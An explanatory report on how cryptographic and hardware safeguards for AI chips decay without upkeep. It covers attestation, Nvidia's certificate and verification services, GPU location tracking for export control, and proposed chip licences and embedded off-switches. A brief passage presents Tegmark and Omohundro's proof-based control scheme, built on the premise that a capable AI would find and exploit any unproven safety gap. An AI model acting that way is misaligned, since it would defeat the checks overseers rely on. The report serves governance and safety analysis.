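# How Cryptographic and Hardware Safeguards for AI Decay Without Upkeep

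## What the safeguards are and what upkeep means

Hardware safeguards for artificial intelligence are functions that engineers build into AI chips, or attach to them, to report on or restrict how people use the chips. Policy writers call them hardware-enabled mechanisms. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes how governments could use them to enforce export controls or to verify an international agreement on the training of large AI models. These mechanisms depend on cryptography, which needs upkeep when it is used in working equipment. Upkeep is the work people must keep doing after a technician installs a chip's safeguard so that it still works, say, six years later.

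Somebody has to guard the secret keys, renew the certificates, publish what to trust and what to stop trusting, patch the firmware, retire old algorithms and replace worn parts. An upkeep lapse occurs when the responsible party misses one of these duties, does it late or abandons it.

### The parts of a safeguard

A digital signature scheme uses two linked numbers, a private key and a public key. The owner keeps the private key secret and uses it to compute a signature on a message. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the message and the key, but cannot feasibly produce a new signature without the private key. The scheme is secure as long as the private key stays secret and the mathematical problem that links the two keys remains hard to solve.

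A public key does not identify its owner. A certificate authority (CA) is an organisation that signs certificates binding a public key to a named device, firm or website. The authority's own key usually has a certificate from a higher authority, and the chain continues upward to a key that no one else vouches for. That key is a root of trust, meaning a key or hardware component that is trusted without being checked and on which all later checks depend. Hardware roots work the same way. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023), written for the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, applies the term to components that a manufacturer must vouch for because the device produces no evidence about them.

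Certificates have an expiry date, after which a careful checker rejects them. This keeps a key that someone forgot about, or stole without anyone noticing, from staying valid forever. Revocation lets the issuer announce that nobody should trust a key, certificate or firmware version any longer, even before it expires. The announcement has no effect on a checker that never fetches it.

Firmware is the low-level software that starts a device and runs its hardware. Secure boot allows only code signed by an accepted key to run during start-up. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) cites Apple's Secure Enclave, a security module in iPhones and MacBooks that lets only legitimate firmware and operating systems run. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a processor feature that isolates a program from the rest of the machine and can attest to it. This lets an outside party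 rely on what the program reports while the chip's user keeps sensitive data private.

A tamper-evident enclosure shows that someone opened it, while a tamper-responsive one also reacts, for example by erasing keys or disabling the chip. Some designs use a physically unclonable function (PUF) instead of a stored key. A PUF is a circuit or material with manufacturing irregularities that the device measures to produce its own key.

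### One attestation from start to finish

Attestation uses most of these parts together. It is a signed statement from a device about its identity and the firmware or software it is running, which a remote party can check. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026), a taxonomy of machine identities, treats the architecture of Birkholz and colleagues as the standard framework for attestation. For example, a regulator might rely on a checking service, called the verifier, to find out whether a chip in a distant data centre runs approved firmware.

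1. The verifier sends the chip a challenge, an unpredictable number that it has not used before (a nonce).
2. A protected component on the chip collects measurements, which are short cryptographic fingerprints of the firmware and drivers. It adds the nonce and signs the whole report with the chip's private key.
3. The verifier checks the signature, then follows the chip's certificate up the chain to a root it already trusts. It looks at the dates and at the revocation lists on the way.
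4. The verifier compares the fingerprints with the reference measurements, the vendor's signed list of correct firmware and driver fingerprints.
5. The verifier passes its result to the regulator, who applies a policy of its own and decides whether to accept the chip.

The nonce prevents anyone from replaying an old report, because the device must sign the report after receiving the challenge. It is weaker evidence that the measurements are recent. Birkholz and colleagues point out that a device may have taken them at start-up, long before signing them, and that its state can change right after it sends the report. The recipient therefore sets a maximum age and rejects anything older. A stricter limit requires more frequent attestation, so someone must keep a verifier running around the clock.

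Birkholz and colleagues list three ways attestation can fail. The evidence may not satisfy the verifier, the result may not satisfy the party that relies on it, or the verifier may be unreachable. Even a working device with genuine firmware and an intact key cannot pass if the organisation behind the verifier has let the service lapse. Most of the continuing work in attestation happens off the chip, at manufacturers, certificate authorities and verifiers. Nvidia, for example, runs attestation services for its own chips.

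### Five ways a safeguard decays

When upkeep lapses, a safeguard that fails open lets the system keep running unprotected, while one that fails closed stops the system. A worse form of failing open, here called false assurance, occurs when the check still runs and passes even though the fact it is meant to confirm is no longer true. It is worse because an operator can notice a missing check but has no reason to investigate one that passes.

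Credential expiry is the most predictable form of decay, since the certificate contains the expiry date from the start. The safeguard fails closed if a strict checker rejects the expired chip, but fails open if an operator has switched off the date check to end an outage. The architecture of Birkholz and colleagues is strict by default, because the relying party does not treat a device as compliant until an authentic result shows that it is. Some designers want to use expiry as a means of control. CNAS proposes an operating licence that the manufacturer or a regulator renews periodically, and a security module that blocks any chip without a current licence or up-to-date firmware. Such schemes need a reliable way to tell when time has run out, but according to Birkholz and colleagues, the only clock in many TEEs lies outside the protected area, so the TEE cannot trust it.

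Keys can be lost or leaked. If a signing key is lost, no one can renew licences, and chips that need them fail closed as the old ones expire. Chips that need only firmware patches keep running, but secure boot rejects new patches because the lost key cannot sign them, so known flaws stay open. A leak creates false assurance because, as Birkholz and colleagues warn, anyone who holds an attestation key can forge evidence, and the forged signatures pass the same checks as genuine ones. The owner must discover the leak, revoke the key and issue another, and every verifier must pick up the revocation. The stakes are higher for licence-signing keys. *Resourced Authority A Mechanism-Design Model for Participatory Governance of Deployed AI Agents* (2026) identifies whoever holds such a key as the governance authority itself, and calls custody of it "a first-class trust assumption, not an implementation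 detail". That seems right, and it makes the custodian's staffing, budget and succession part of the safeguard.

Cryptographic algorithms weaken even if nobody touches the chip, because mathematicians find better attacks and computers get faster. A large enough quantum computer would break the public-key signatures most widely used today. Once forgery becomes practical, every device that depends on the algorithm gives false assurance, even if its owner kept the key safe. The remedy is to move to another algorithm, such as a post-quantum signature, which is designed to resist attacks by both quantum and ordinary computers. This requires cryptographic agility, the ability to replace an algorithm or key in a deployed system without replacing the system. A chip whose first check is stored in read-only memory may lack this ability. Its verifiers must then either retire the algorithm, which makes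 the chip fail closed, or keep accepting signatures that an attacker could forge.

Vendors stop supporting products when they go out of business or move on to newer ones. If the vendor also ran the verifier, attestation ends when that service does, and each relying party's rule for a missing answer determines whether the safeguard fails closed or open. If the service survives but the patches stop, attestation gives false assurance. The chip correctly reports that it runs the last approved firmware, and the fingerprints match the reference measurements, but that firmware has a publicly known vulnerability.

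Physical safeguards wear out as batteries run down, seals grow brittle and sensors drift. The effect of a dead battery depends on the device's design. If the battery powers the memory that holds the keys, the keys are lost and the device fails closed. If it powers only the tamper sensors, the device keeps working without tamper detection, and unless it reports the dead battery, its owner wrongly believes it is still protected. Ageing parts can also trigger the protection by mistake. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) note in *Provably safe systems* that hardware which erases its keys or destroys its own components on tampering "risks becoming a denial-of-service vector". They have attackers in mind, but a faulty sensor could do the same damage without one.

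Failing closed can be unsafe. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, give the example of a self-driving car, whose controller nobody can safely switch off in traffic. They call for a trustworthy backup system that brings the machine to a safe state. If a safeguard fails closed too often, management may also have it disabled, leaving the system to run without it. An operator whose data centre stands idle over an expired certificate has a strong motive to disable the check.

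### What a proof covers and what upkeep supplies

Some of the most ambitious plans for AI safety depend on hardware of this kind. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argue that mathematical proof is the only reliable way to control artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or surpasses people at most tasks). They want powerful computers to run only proof-carrying code, which is software that comes with a formal proof that it meets a stated specification. Finding such a proof may take an advanced AI, but checking one is easy, and they cite a proof verifier written in 300 lines of Python. The AI that wrote the code and the proof therefore does not have to be trustworthy, as long as the checker is.

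But whoever controls an ordinary computer can skip the check. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore call for provably compliant hardware, physical devices that operate under a "provable contract". Before the device acts, secure hardware checks that the action complies with a formal specification. The check may involve a proof, a cryptographic signature or both. An AI chip of this type could not run code that lacked a valid proof, and they compare its guarantees, as far as the software is concerned, to immutable laws of physics. In a talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark says he means "provable" in the strong sense that physical law rules the harm out.

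Tegmark and Omohundro's case for proof over testing relies on Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement that is true in all models of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. They argue that because computers have finitely many states, a safety property that has no proof can be violated in some way, and a sufficiently capable AI may find it. The weak point is that the axioms describe the chip formally, so a proof applies to the physical chip only as far as that description is accurate. Tegmark and Omohundro accept that they need precise models of the hardware and of the adversary's capabilities, and they list a framework for compliant hardware and provable models of tamper detection among the problems still to solve.

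Dalrymple and colleagues define guaranteed safe AI so that the guarantee depends on assumptions. A system qualifies if a verifier shows that it meets a safety specification relative to a world model, a mathematical description of how the system affects its surroundings. One of their examples is an AI that allocates work in a computing centre and keeps out unauthorised applications. The world model in that example includes "cryptographically secured hardware", so the proof assumes that the hardware is secure.

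A proof covers a design under assumptions: that the private key is secret, the algorithm is hard to break, the clock is right, and the tamper sensor has power. Safeguards need upkeep because these assumptions can stop being true even though the proof remains valid. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a world model's assumptions "may hold only part of the time", and want someone to be able to monitor them while the system runs. They calculate that, in a simple case where the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a property that holds in the model will hold in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If each step is a month and ε is 1%, a figure chosen only for illustration, the lower bound after six years is 0.99⁷², or a little under one half. In practice, the risk varies from month to month, because a certificate expires on a known date and a diligent owner renews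 it beforehand.

Critics have focused on the same weak point. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated* objects that the framework only moves the problem, since someone must still show that the world model matches the world, and would rather spend the effort on analysing threats directly. The essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* urges extreme scepticism about strong guarantees in the near term. In a reply to the essay, Omohundro agreed with most of its specific comments but drew different conclusions, because he thinks both adversaries and AI systems' mathematical abilities are about to grow much stronger. Better mathematics would improve the proofs and perhaps the models, but certificates would still need to be renewed.

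The proposed devices also need upkeep. Tegmark and Omohundro describe programs with a built-in expiry date, which need a secure clock, and chips that stop without a steady supply of short-lived cryptographic tokens. If the issuer stops supplying tokens, deliberately or by accident, every system that depends on them halts. Contracts need updating too, so Tegmark and Omohundro propose "meta-contracts", which might set a voting procedure for changes, though people still have to hold the vote. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest deploying an AI system for a limited period, after which it shuts down or enters a safe mode unless someone verifies it again. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), based on an idea Dalrymple originated, proposes putting a checking processor and a tamper-proof enclosure on the chip.

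Tegmark and Omohundro repeat the well-known claim that the code against unauthorised launch of American nuclear missiles was eight zeros for 15 years. If so, a proof that the lock opened only to the correct code would have been sound throughout, even though the code was easy to guess.

### What the evidence can show

Vendor documentation shows which duties exist and who has promised to perform them, but it is not evidence that anyone does. Design proposals are further from practice, since they describe the upkeep a mechanism would need if someone built it. Theory can be used to calculate an expected lifetime from failure rates, but the result is only as good as the rates. Standards and migration records show when institutions planned to retire an algorithm and how late they were.

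Laboratory tests can isolate a cause, such as heat or damp, but they usually compress years of ageing into weeks. Field measurements come closest to answering the question of the six-year-old chip, because they count how many real devices received a fix and how soon. They miss devices that can't be reached from outside, which may be the neglected ones. Case reports prove that a given failure can happen and often explain why, but they can't be used to estimate how often it happens, because successful renewals aren't written up.

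Most of this evidence comes from comparable systems such as websites, phones and personal computers, because safeguards specific to AI are too new to have a six-year service record. In December 2024, CNAS described hardware-enabled mechanisms as common in defence, consumer electronics and finance but underexplored for high-performance AI hardware. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) finds that traditional computing already uses many of the components, and calls for more research on adapting them and protecting them from tampering. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* was still sorting twenty proposed mechanisms by feasibility.

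Safeguards for AI share some components with ordinary computing, and these decay in the same way. A certificate on an AI chip, for example, expires just as a website's does. The comparison is weaker when the attackers differ. CNAS cautions that commercial versions of these technologies are not typically built to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access, and estimates that hardening them would take 18 months to four years. Records from ordinary computing therefore mostly show the effects of neglect, while an AI safeguard held by an adversary would face neglect and attack together. However, a data centre has professional staff and large numbers of identical machines, which should make patching easier than it is across millions of household devices.

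*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) predicts that even if governments require safeguards in new data-centre chips, those already in circulation will stay in use for a substantial transition period. Some of these older chips predate any attestation capability, so they have no safeguard to maintain, and their share of the world's computing power will shrink only as newer hardware comes in.

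## Documentation of deployed AI chips: the services behind each attestation

Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, sells graphics processing units (GPUs) that can already attest to their own firmware. Blackwell followed the Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, and Vera Rubin is the newest. Attestation on these chips supports confidential computing, a mode that encrypts customers' data and AI models while they are in use so that whoever runs the data centre cannot read them. Nvidia designed attestation for this purpose, but a regulator checking a chip remotely would need the same keys, certificates and services.

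### From the fused key to the verdict

During manufacture, Nvidia fuses a private signing key into each GPU. According to Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, this key is the foundation of the attestation chain, and the chip never exposes it to software, firmware or the host computer. A chain of five certificates connects the GPU to an Nvidia root. Nvidia runs its own certificate authority for this, Nvidia Device Identity Services, which has a device root and two levels of intermediate certificates below it (Nvidia, 2023).

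Someone has to guard a private key at every level. Nvidia says that for its switch trays, which connect GPUs within a rack, a central company service manages the root key, headquarters stores the second-level key, and third-level authorities at the manufacturing facilities certify the devices. Nvidia may guard its GPU keys the same way, but that description doesn't cover them. Customers cannot always substitute their own authority. For the separate security chips in its systems, called external roots of trust, Nvidia supports only certificates that it issued (Nvidia, 2026).

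When a confidential workload starts, the GPU's driver collects a signed report. To check the report, the verifier relies on three services that Nvidia calls the Attestation Suite.

- The revocation service tells the verifier whether Nvidia has revoked a certificate. It uses the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), a standard way of asking about one certificate at a time.
- The Reference Integrity Manifest (RIM) service hosts the reference measurements. These come as signed files, or manifests, for each version of the driver and of the vBIOS, the GPU's start-up firmware.
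- The Nvidia Remote Attestation Service (NRAS) is a ready-made verifier that returns a signed verdict, called a token.

If attestation succeeds, the customer releases secrets such as the key that decrypts a model. Nvidia produces manifests when it builds the vBIOS, so every release adds a file that the company has to sign and keep online for as long as anyone runs that version.

Nvidia describes this exchange as typically a one-time event at start-up. A server that runs for months between restarts therefore keeps its passing result even if Nvidia revokes its firmware in the second week, unless the customer repeats the exchange. A maximum age for evidence, which Birkholz and colleagues discuss, would limit the problem, but the customer has to set it.

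### How long the certificates last

The shortest deadline is one day. In the sample exchange in Nvidia's *API Documentation*, the revocation service's answer is dated 11 September 2024 and expires 24 hours later. The service signs its answers with its own certificate, which in the sample was valid from 31 October 2023 to 31 October 2026. Nvidia needed a successor by that date to keep this part of the service working, but a sample from 2024 can't show whether it had one. The issuer's name contains "GH100", the designation of the Hopper chip, so Nvidia seems to use separate certificates for each generation. If so, it could let Hopper's lapse without disturbing newer chips.

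Intel (2026) is the best source of expiry dates for the chip and its software. Intel's attestation service, Intel Trust Authority, also handles Nvidia GPUs, and its June 2026 documentation includes a sample token for Blackwell chips. In that token, the device's certificates expire on 31 December 9999, a date that certificate standards reserve for certificates with no set end. The certificate for the vBIOS manifest expires on 17 October 2027, and the one for the driver manifest expires on 8 December 2027. Other chips and drivers may have different dates.

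With these dates, the chip's identity cannot lapse through neglect, so no one has to renew it on hardware that may be hard to reach. But expiry also cannot invalidate a leaked key, and researchers have already extracted attestation keys from working processors. If a key leaked from one of these GPUs, revocation would be the only remedy.

The manifests have the opposite weakness. Suppose an operator installs the sample's driver and vBIOS on a Blackwell server and leaves the machine alone. If Nvidia has not issued a manifest with a fresh certificate by mid-October 2027, a strict verifier will begin to reject the server, even though its key is intact and its firmware is genuine and unchanged.

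### Expired, revoked and on hold

In the current format in Nvidia's *GPU Claims*, a verifier reports on three certificate chains, one each for the device, the driver manifest and the vBIOS manifest. For each chain it gives the expiry date, a status of valid, expired, invalid or revoked, the reason for any revocation, and whether the revocation service's response was authentic and fresh. The previous version reduced most of this to a single true or false value for each chain. A customer whose check failed could not tell from that value whether Nvidia had missed a renewal or revoked a certificate, which call for different actions.

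Nvidia's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* lists remedies for attestation failures. If Nvidia has revoked a certificate in the GPU's own chain, the operator should stop using the device or software and get a replacement. If Nvidia has revoked a driver or vBIOS, the operator must switch to a version that has not been revoked. If the measurements still don't match when the software is supported and the chip is in its normal production mode, the operator should find a replacement system.

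The guide lists an error code for expiry but no remedy. An operator can't renew Nvidia's certificate, but it can install a newer driver or vBIOS whose manifest expires later, or report the problem and wait. Neither option helps much when a chip generation no longer receives new releases.

When NRAS encounters an error of this kind, it returns the code with an empty result. The customer gets no verdict and should withhold its secrets, so confidential computing fails closed. The same happens when NRAS cannot reach the revocation service or find the right manifest. The GPU keeps running, because attestation controls only access to secrets. A data centre that runs ordinary workloads outside the confidential mode may not notice the lapse, which a regulator would regard as failing open.

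Some settings let an operator relax the checks. Nvidia can place a certificate on hold, which is a revocation it can later lift. The attestation software rejects a manifest whose certificate is on hold by default, but the readme reproduced by Socket, a software security company, documents a setting that makes the software accept it. Accepting the manifest is reasonable when the operator knows why Nvidia imposed the hold. But if the operator turns the setting on to end an outage and forgets about it, the attestation gives false assurance.

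Nvidia's sample query to the revocation service also omits the nonce and turns off verification of the answer. That is harmless in a demonstration, but a team that copied the command into a production system would be trusting unverified answers.

### What local checking still needs from Nvidia

An operator may not want to depend on a remote verifier, because its data centre is isolated or because an outage at Nvidia would stop its work. Nvidia's *Advanced Documentation* lists a local verifier and customer-managed attestation as alternatives to NRAS, though it labels NRAS "Most Secure".

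In its standard arrangement, Intel Trust Authority still depends on NRAS. Intel checks the processor's evidence itself but forwards the GPU's evidence to NRAS. If NRAS is slow or unavailable, Intel issues no token, even if the processor's evidence was good. A long delay can also outlast the nonce, and the customer must then start again. Intel clearly expects interruptions, since it recommends that customers write their software to retry, but neither its manual nor Nvidia's guides record how often they happen.

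Intel's optional local verifier does the comparison on Intel's side, without calling NRAS. It still relies on two other Nvidia services, one for manifests and one for the revocation status of certificates. Intel claims only that the verifier reduces the "real-time dependency" on NRAS, which is accurate.

A fully offline site could store manifests in advance, since Nvidia's local tool accepts a path to a manifest file, and the copies would work until their certificates expired. Storing revocation responses is less useful, because a response like the one in Nvidia's sample is out of date after a day and a saved response cannot contain the fresh nonce that the verifier checks for. An offline operator must bring in new responses through some controlled connection or accept that it will not learn of revocations.

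Under any international agreement that uses these chips, Nvidia, an American company, would still supply the lists of correct firmware and revoked devices, even if each country ran its own verifier. The parties would need either a promise from Nvidia or the right to host both services themselves.

### Service keys and licences

In 2025, Nvidia announced that all three services would require an API key, a secret string that identifies the customer, from 15 August that year. The notice was ambiguous, because Nvidia also said in it that requests without a key would only be rate-limited after that date.

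The milder version seems to have taken effect. Nvidia's *Authentication Key Generation* tells customers to create one service key for the remote verifier, the revocation service and the manifest service. Yet Nvidia lets anyone list the available manifests without authentication, and Intel's documentation of June 2026, ten months after the deadline, still describes the key as optional. Intel strongly recommends a key for production use, warning that without one Nvidia does not guarantee availability and may throttle requests.

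Throttling could cause the most trouble after a power cut. Intel accepts up to eight GPUs in one request, so a site that restarts 10,000 GPUs at once needs at least 1,250 requests, and some of their nonces may expire in the queue. The operator must also store the key securely, because Nvidia displays it in full only once, and must revoke and replace it if it leaks. A firm that sells a paid service with Nvidia's attestation software needs a commercial licence. An unpaid invoice or a departed employee's account could therefore interrupt attestation on working chips.

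Customers must also keep up with changes to the interface. Nvidia has deprecated the first version of the NRAS interface, and the NRAS result format has reached version 3. Intel has deprecated its older request fields for single GPUs, and customers who attest several GPUs at once need policies that read the new format. A staffed cloud provider can handle these updates with little work, but they are needed every year or two.

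### Fleet Intelligence

Fleet Intelligence is a free monitoring service for owners, operators and cloud tenants of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs. The operator installs a small program, called an agent, on each server. The agent collects data on power use, temperature, utilisation, memory errors, network links and the versions of drivers and firmware, and sends it to a service that Nvidia hosts. Nvidia has published the agent's source code, so customers can inspect what it sends, and describes the agent as read-only, meaning that it makes no changes to the server.

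The service can also collect attestation evidence and pass it to NRAS, daily or on demand. Daily checks improve on a single check at start-up because a revocation should show up within about a day, even on a server that never restarts. This depends on the operator keeping the agent installed and connected. If the agent stops, the dashboard stops receiving data but the GPU keeps working.

Fleet Intelligence monitors Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, but provides attestation only for Blackwell and Vera Rubin. Nvidia's announcement doesn't explain why Hopper is excluded, and the hardware alone can't be the reason, since Intel Trust Authority attests Hopper H100s through NRAS. A Hopper operator can use Fleet Intelligence to see which chips it has and how hot they run, but would have to arrange attestation separately, through the confidential computing tools, to get cryptographic proof that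 the chips are genuine and their firmware is unaltered.

This gap matters for governance because older chips will lose firmware support first, and some will change hands as data centres replace them. Unlike chips that predate attestation, Hopper has the capability, but the tool that would use it every day does not cover Hopper.

### Who maintains each component

The table sets out the duties behind one attestation, together with the Fleet Intelligence agent. Dates are those in Nvidia's and Intel's samples.

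| Component | Who maintains it | What triggers renewal | What happens on a lapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device key and certificate | Nvidia, at manufacture | No scheduled renewal (expiry in the year 9999); a leak calls for revocation | After revocation, verification fails and the operator must replace the GPU |
| Root and intermediate keys | Nvidia | Expiry or compromise | Chips below the affected certificate fail; an undetected leak gives false assurance |
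| Revocation answers | Nvidia | Every 24 hours | The verifier cannot confirm that certificates are still good, and NRAS returns an error |
| Certificate that signs those answers | Nvidia | Every three years | Strict verifiers reject the answers |
| Reference measurements | Nvidia | Each driver or vBIOS release, and certificate expiry (October and December 2027) | NRAS returns an error; Nvidia's guide gives no remedy for expiry |
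| NRAS | Nvidia | Continuous operation | Customers get no verdict; a local verifier avoids this |
| Installed driver and vBIOS | Operator | Revocation or the end of support for a version | Attestation fails until the operator installs an acceptable version |
| Service key and licence | Operator | Leak of the key; licence terms | Nvidia may throttle requests; paid services lose permission to use the software |
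| Verifier software and policy | Operator, customer or a firm such as Intel | New chips and result formats | The verifier may not recognise a chip or read its results |
| Fleet Intelligence agent | Operator installs it; Nvidia runs the service | Continuous operation | Monitoring stops and the chip keeps running |

Nvidia performs most of these duties for all of its customers. This is efficient, and a large company with a commercial interest in the service is more likely to remember a renewal than thousands of separate operators are. But a single missed deadline could affect every chip of a generation at once.

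None of these documents commits Nvidia to running the services for a retired generation for any set number of years. A buyer who installs a Blackwell server in 2026 gets a device certificate with no end date, but no promise that the revocation and manifest services will still support the server in 2032. Intel has already retired one of its own attestation services. A regulator that planned to rely on attestation could ask for a minimum service term in the purchase contract, or require the vendor to hand over the manifests and revocation data when it ends the services.

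The manuals appear not to have kept up with changes to the software. Nvidia's description of the current result format still lists only Hopper and the generation before it, Ampere, as valid chip architectures, but Intel's sample shows a Blackwell chip passing the same check. This is a reason for caution about any claim supported only by the manuals.

### Tracking where chips are

Fleet Intelligence began as a tool for running data centres efficiently, and Nvidia extended its use to export control on 30 November 2026. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that Nvidia will require some overseas cloud providers that specialise in AI computing to use the tool, so that the US Commerce Department can audit which chips they have and where. Nvidia will also visit customers' sites after delivery. The company said the tool covered more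 than 100,000 data-centre GPUs.

That figure is small for Nvidia, which runs hundreds of thousands of GPUs in its own cloud. It also doesn't distinguish chips that attest from Hopper chips that the service only monitors.

The requirement covers neoclouds outside the United States. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, notes that Nvidia announced it alongside plans to implement new Commerce Department rules on remote access to GPU servers, which concern countries such as Malaysia and Singapore. Earlier in November, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relayed a report that cloud providers in the region must join a monitoring programme to qualify as official partners. Partner status would give Nvidia some leverage over a provider that let the agent lapse. However, Nvidia has disclosed no enforcement procedure or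 penalty, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

The service estimates location from server data and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). The delay limits how far away a machine can be, because no signal travels faster than light. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip between a server with a known position and the machine takes 10 milliseconds, the machine is at most about 1,000 kilometres of cable away. Network equipment adds delay, which makes the machine look farther away than it is. Using several reference servers in different places narrows the estimate.

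The calculation locates whichever machine replied. Tying the result to a particular GPU requires the chip to sign the reply with its own key, which in turn requires all the certificates and services in the table. Fleet Intelligence does not attest Hopper chips, so their locations depend on what the host software reports. Someone must also keep the reference servers running and follow up when a chip stops reporting. The chip may have been smuggled, but it may also have a broken network card or a new owner who never installed the agent. Site visits can settle such cases if Nvidia or the Commerce Department has the staff to make them.

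The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would have the US Commerce Department require a location or inventory mechanism for advanced AI chips sent abroad. The drafts allow several methods. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections of facilities, signed declarations by companies and location signals from the chips. Location signals are the hardest to evade. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) reports that, according to a September study by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, they are also the cheapest.

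In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and cosponsor, later said that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could do the tracking. His account was weak evidence at first, because they put nothing in writing and Nvidia did not confirm it. The 30 November announcement made it much more believable. However, Nvidia has promised to track only some customers' chips, while the bill would cover advanced chips exported by any company.

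By early December 2026, the bill was close to passing. On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, approved its inclusion in the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. He was the last lawmaker whose consent it needed, according to Eastland's unnamed sources in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Mint's *The Nvidia scandal is emboldening China hawks* still described a potential showdown with President Trump over the chip measures.

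The act would help find chips, but it would not disable smuggled ones. Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require each advanced processor to verify a licence before connecting.

The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March 2026 gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) objects that this is too slow and that "periodic" inspections need not be random or at short notice, which would give a dishonest operator time to prepare. Rehman acknowledges having no legal training, but the point about notice is sound. The deadline clause also requires a mechanism that allows "reliable verification" and judges feasibility by the techniques available on the day of enactment, but it sets no period for which anyone must keep that mechanism working after the chip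 has left the country.

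## Design proposals: the upkeep that chip licences and updatable controls would need

Foster's planned bill would make each advanced processor verify a licence, and researchers have published designs for such licences. James Petrie, an AI hardware researcher, wrote or co-wrote the three discussed here, all of which are still proposals. These designs go further than Nvidia's attestation because the chip itself would stop or limit its work when an authorisation runs out.

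### Firmware licences

A licence in these designs, like the operating licence that CNAS proposes, is a signed message that lets a chip run for a limited period. An authority can withdraw permission by not sending a renewal, instead of sending a remote stop command. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* points out that the owner controls what reaches the chip and could block such a command. An owner who wants to keep using the chip has no reason to block a renewal.

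Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, proposes adding a licence requirement to existing chips through a firmware update. He estimates that chips could support it within a year if they have three fairly common features: firmware verification, the signature check used in secure boot; rollback protection, which stops an owner from reinstalling old firmware that had no licence check; and secure memory that keeps its contents when the power is off. Manufacturers might accept the scheme because it could let them sell to customers whom export rules now exclude.

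In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), the manufacturer or a regulator would issue the licences. A regulator that held the licence key would still depend on the manufacturer, because secure boot accepts only firmware that the manufacturer has signed. Both keys therefore need protection. The firmware-signing key is at least as sensitive as the licence key, since its holder could sign firmware with no licence check.

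The chip also has to measure how long it has been running. Petrie and Aarne suggest either a secure real-time clock or a cycle counter, which counts the processor's own ticks. A clock needs power even when the chip is off, while a counter stops when the chip does, so an owner could leave chips idle and save up permitted use for later. To address this, they suggest usage reports, which someone would have to collect and read.

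Each licence can also set a minimum firmware version, and a chip with older firmware then stops even if it has run for only a day since its last licence. This makes patching compulsory, but an operator with three-month licences can still ignore a patch for up to three months. Shorter licences reduce this delay but require more renewals. A million chips on three-month licences need four million renewals a year, or about 11,000 a day.

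Computers can easily sign that many messages, but deciding who should get one is slower. This is particularly true if the authority makes renewal conditional on evidence of how the owner used the chips, as Petrie and Aarne suggest. Auditors would then have to finish their work before every deadline, and a backlog could stop chips whose owners had done nothing wrong.

### The embedded off-switch

Secure boot does not fully withstand physical attack, so a firmware licence has a single point of failure. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) proposes replacing that single point with thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, spread across the chip. Each block controls a minor but necessary operation, such as routing data, and stops it unless the block has recent authorisation. Anyone trying to use the chip without permission would have to disable most of the blocks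 without damaging the circuits around them. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of an Nvidia H100.

The blocks get their authorisation in four steps.

1. Each block generates a random nonce.
2. The chip's owner passes the nonces to the authoriser.
3. The authoriser signs a licence for each nonce with its private key.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key built into its circuit and adds a fixed amount to its usage allowance.

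The allowance falls by one with every operation, and the block halts at zero. The main design therefore needs no clock, and a busy chip uses up its licence sooner than an idle one. The allowance also resets to zero whenever the chip loses power, so after a one-minute power cut, a data centre cannot resume work until the authoriser has issued a new licence for every block on every chip.

This makes the authoriser's job much larger than under a firmware licence. In one calculation, Petrie assumes a million chips with 1,000 blocks each and two licences per block per day. That comes to two billion signatures a day, or about 23,000 a second. (He puts the five-year total at 36 trillion, but his inputs multiply to about 3.7 trillion. The slip does not affect his argument, which is that a 128-bit nonce will almost never repeat.)

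He also recommends that the signing keys work only when several independent parties cooperate, and that the parties keep the keys in hardware security modules, which are protected devices for storing and using keys. At 23,000 signatures a second, the parties would have to automate their cooperation. Each would run a service around the clock, and its staff would have little chance to consider individual requests.

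The public keys are a permanent part of the circuit. Petrie chose this to prevent anyone from configuring a chip with the wrong key, by accident or on purpose. In the main design, the chip also holds no secret for a thief to extract. But if a private key leaks, its owner cannot revoke it on chips already sold. Petrie's proposal to use different keys for different batches only limits how many chips are affected. If someone destroys all copies of a private key, the chips that depend on it stop working permanently. He therefore recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places, although each backup must also be guarded.

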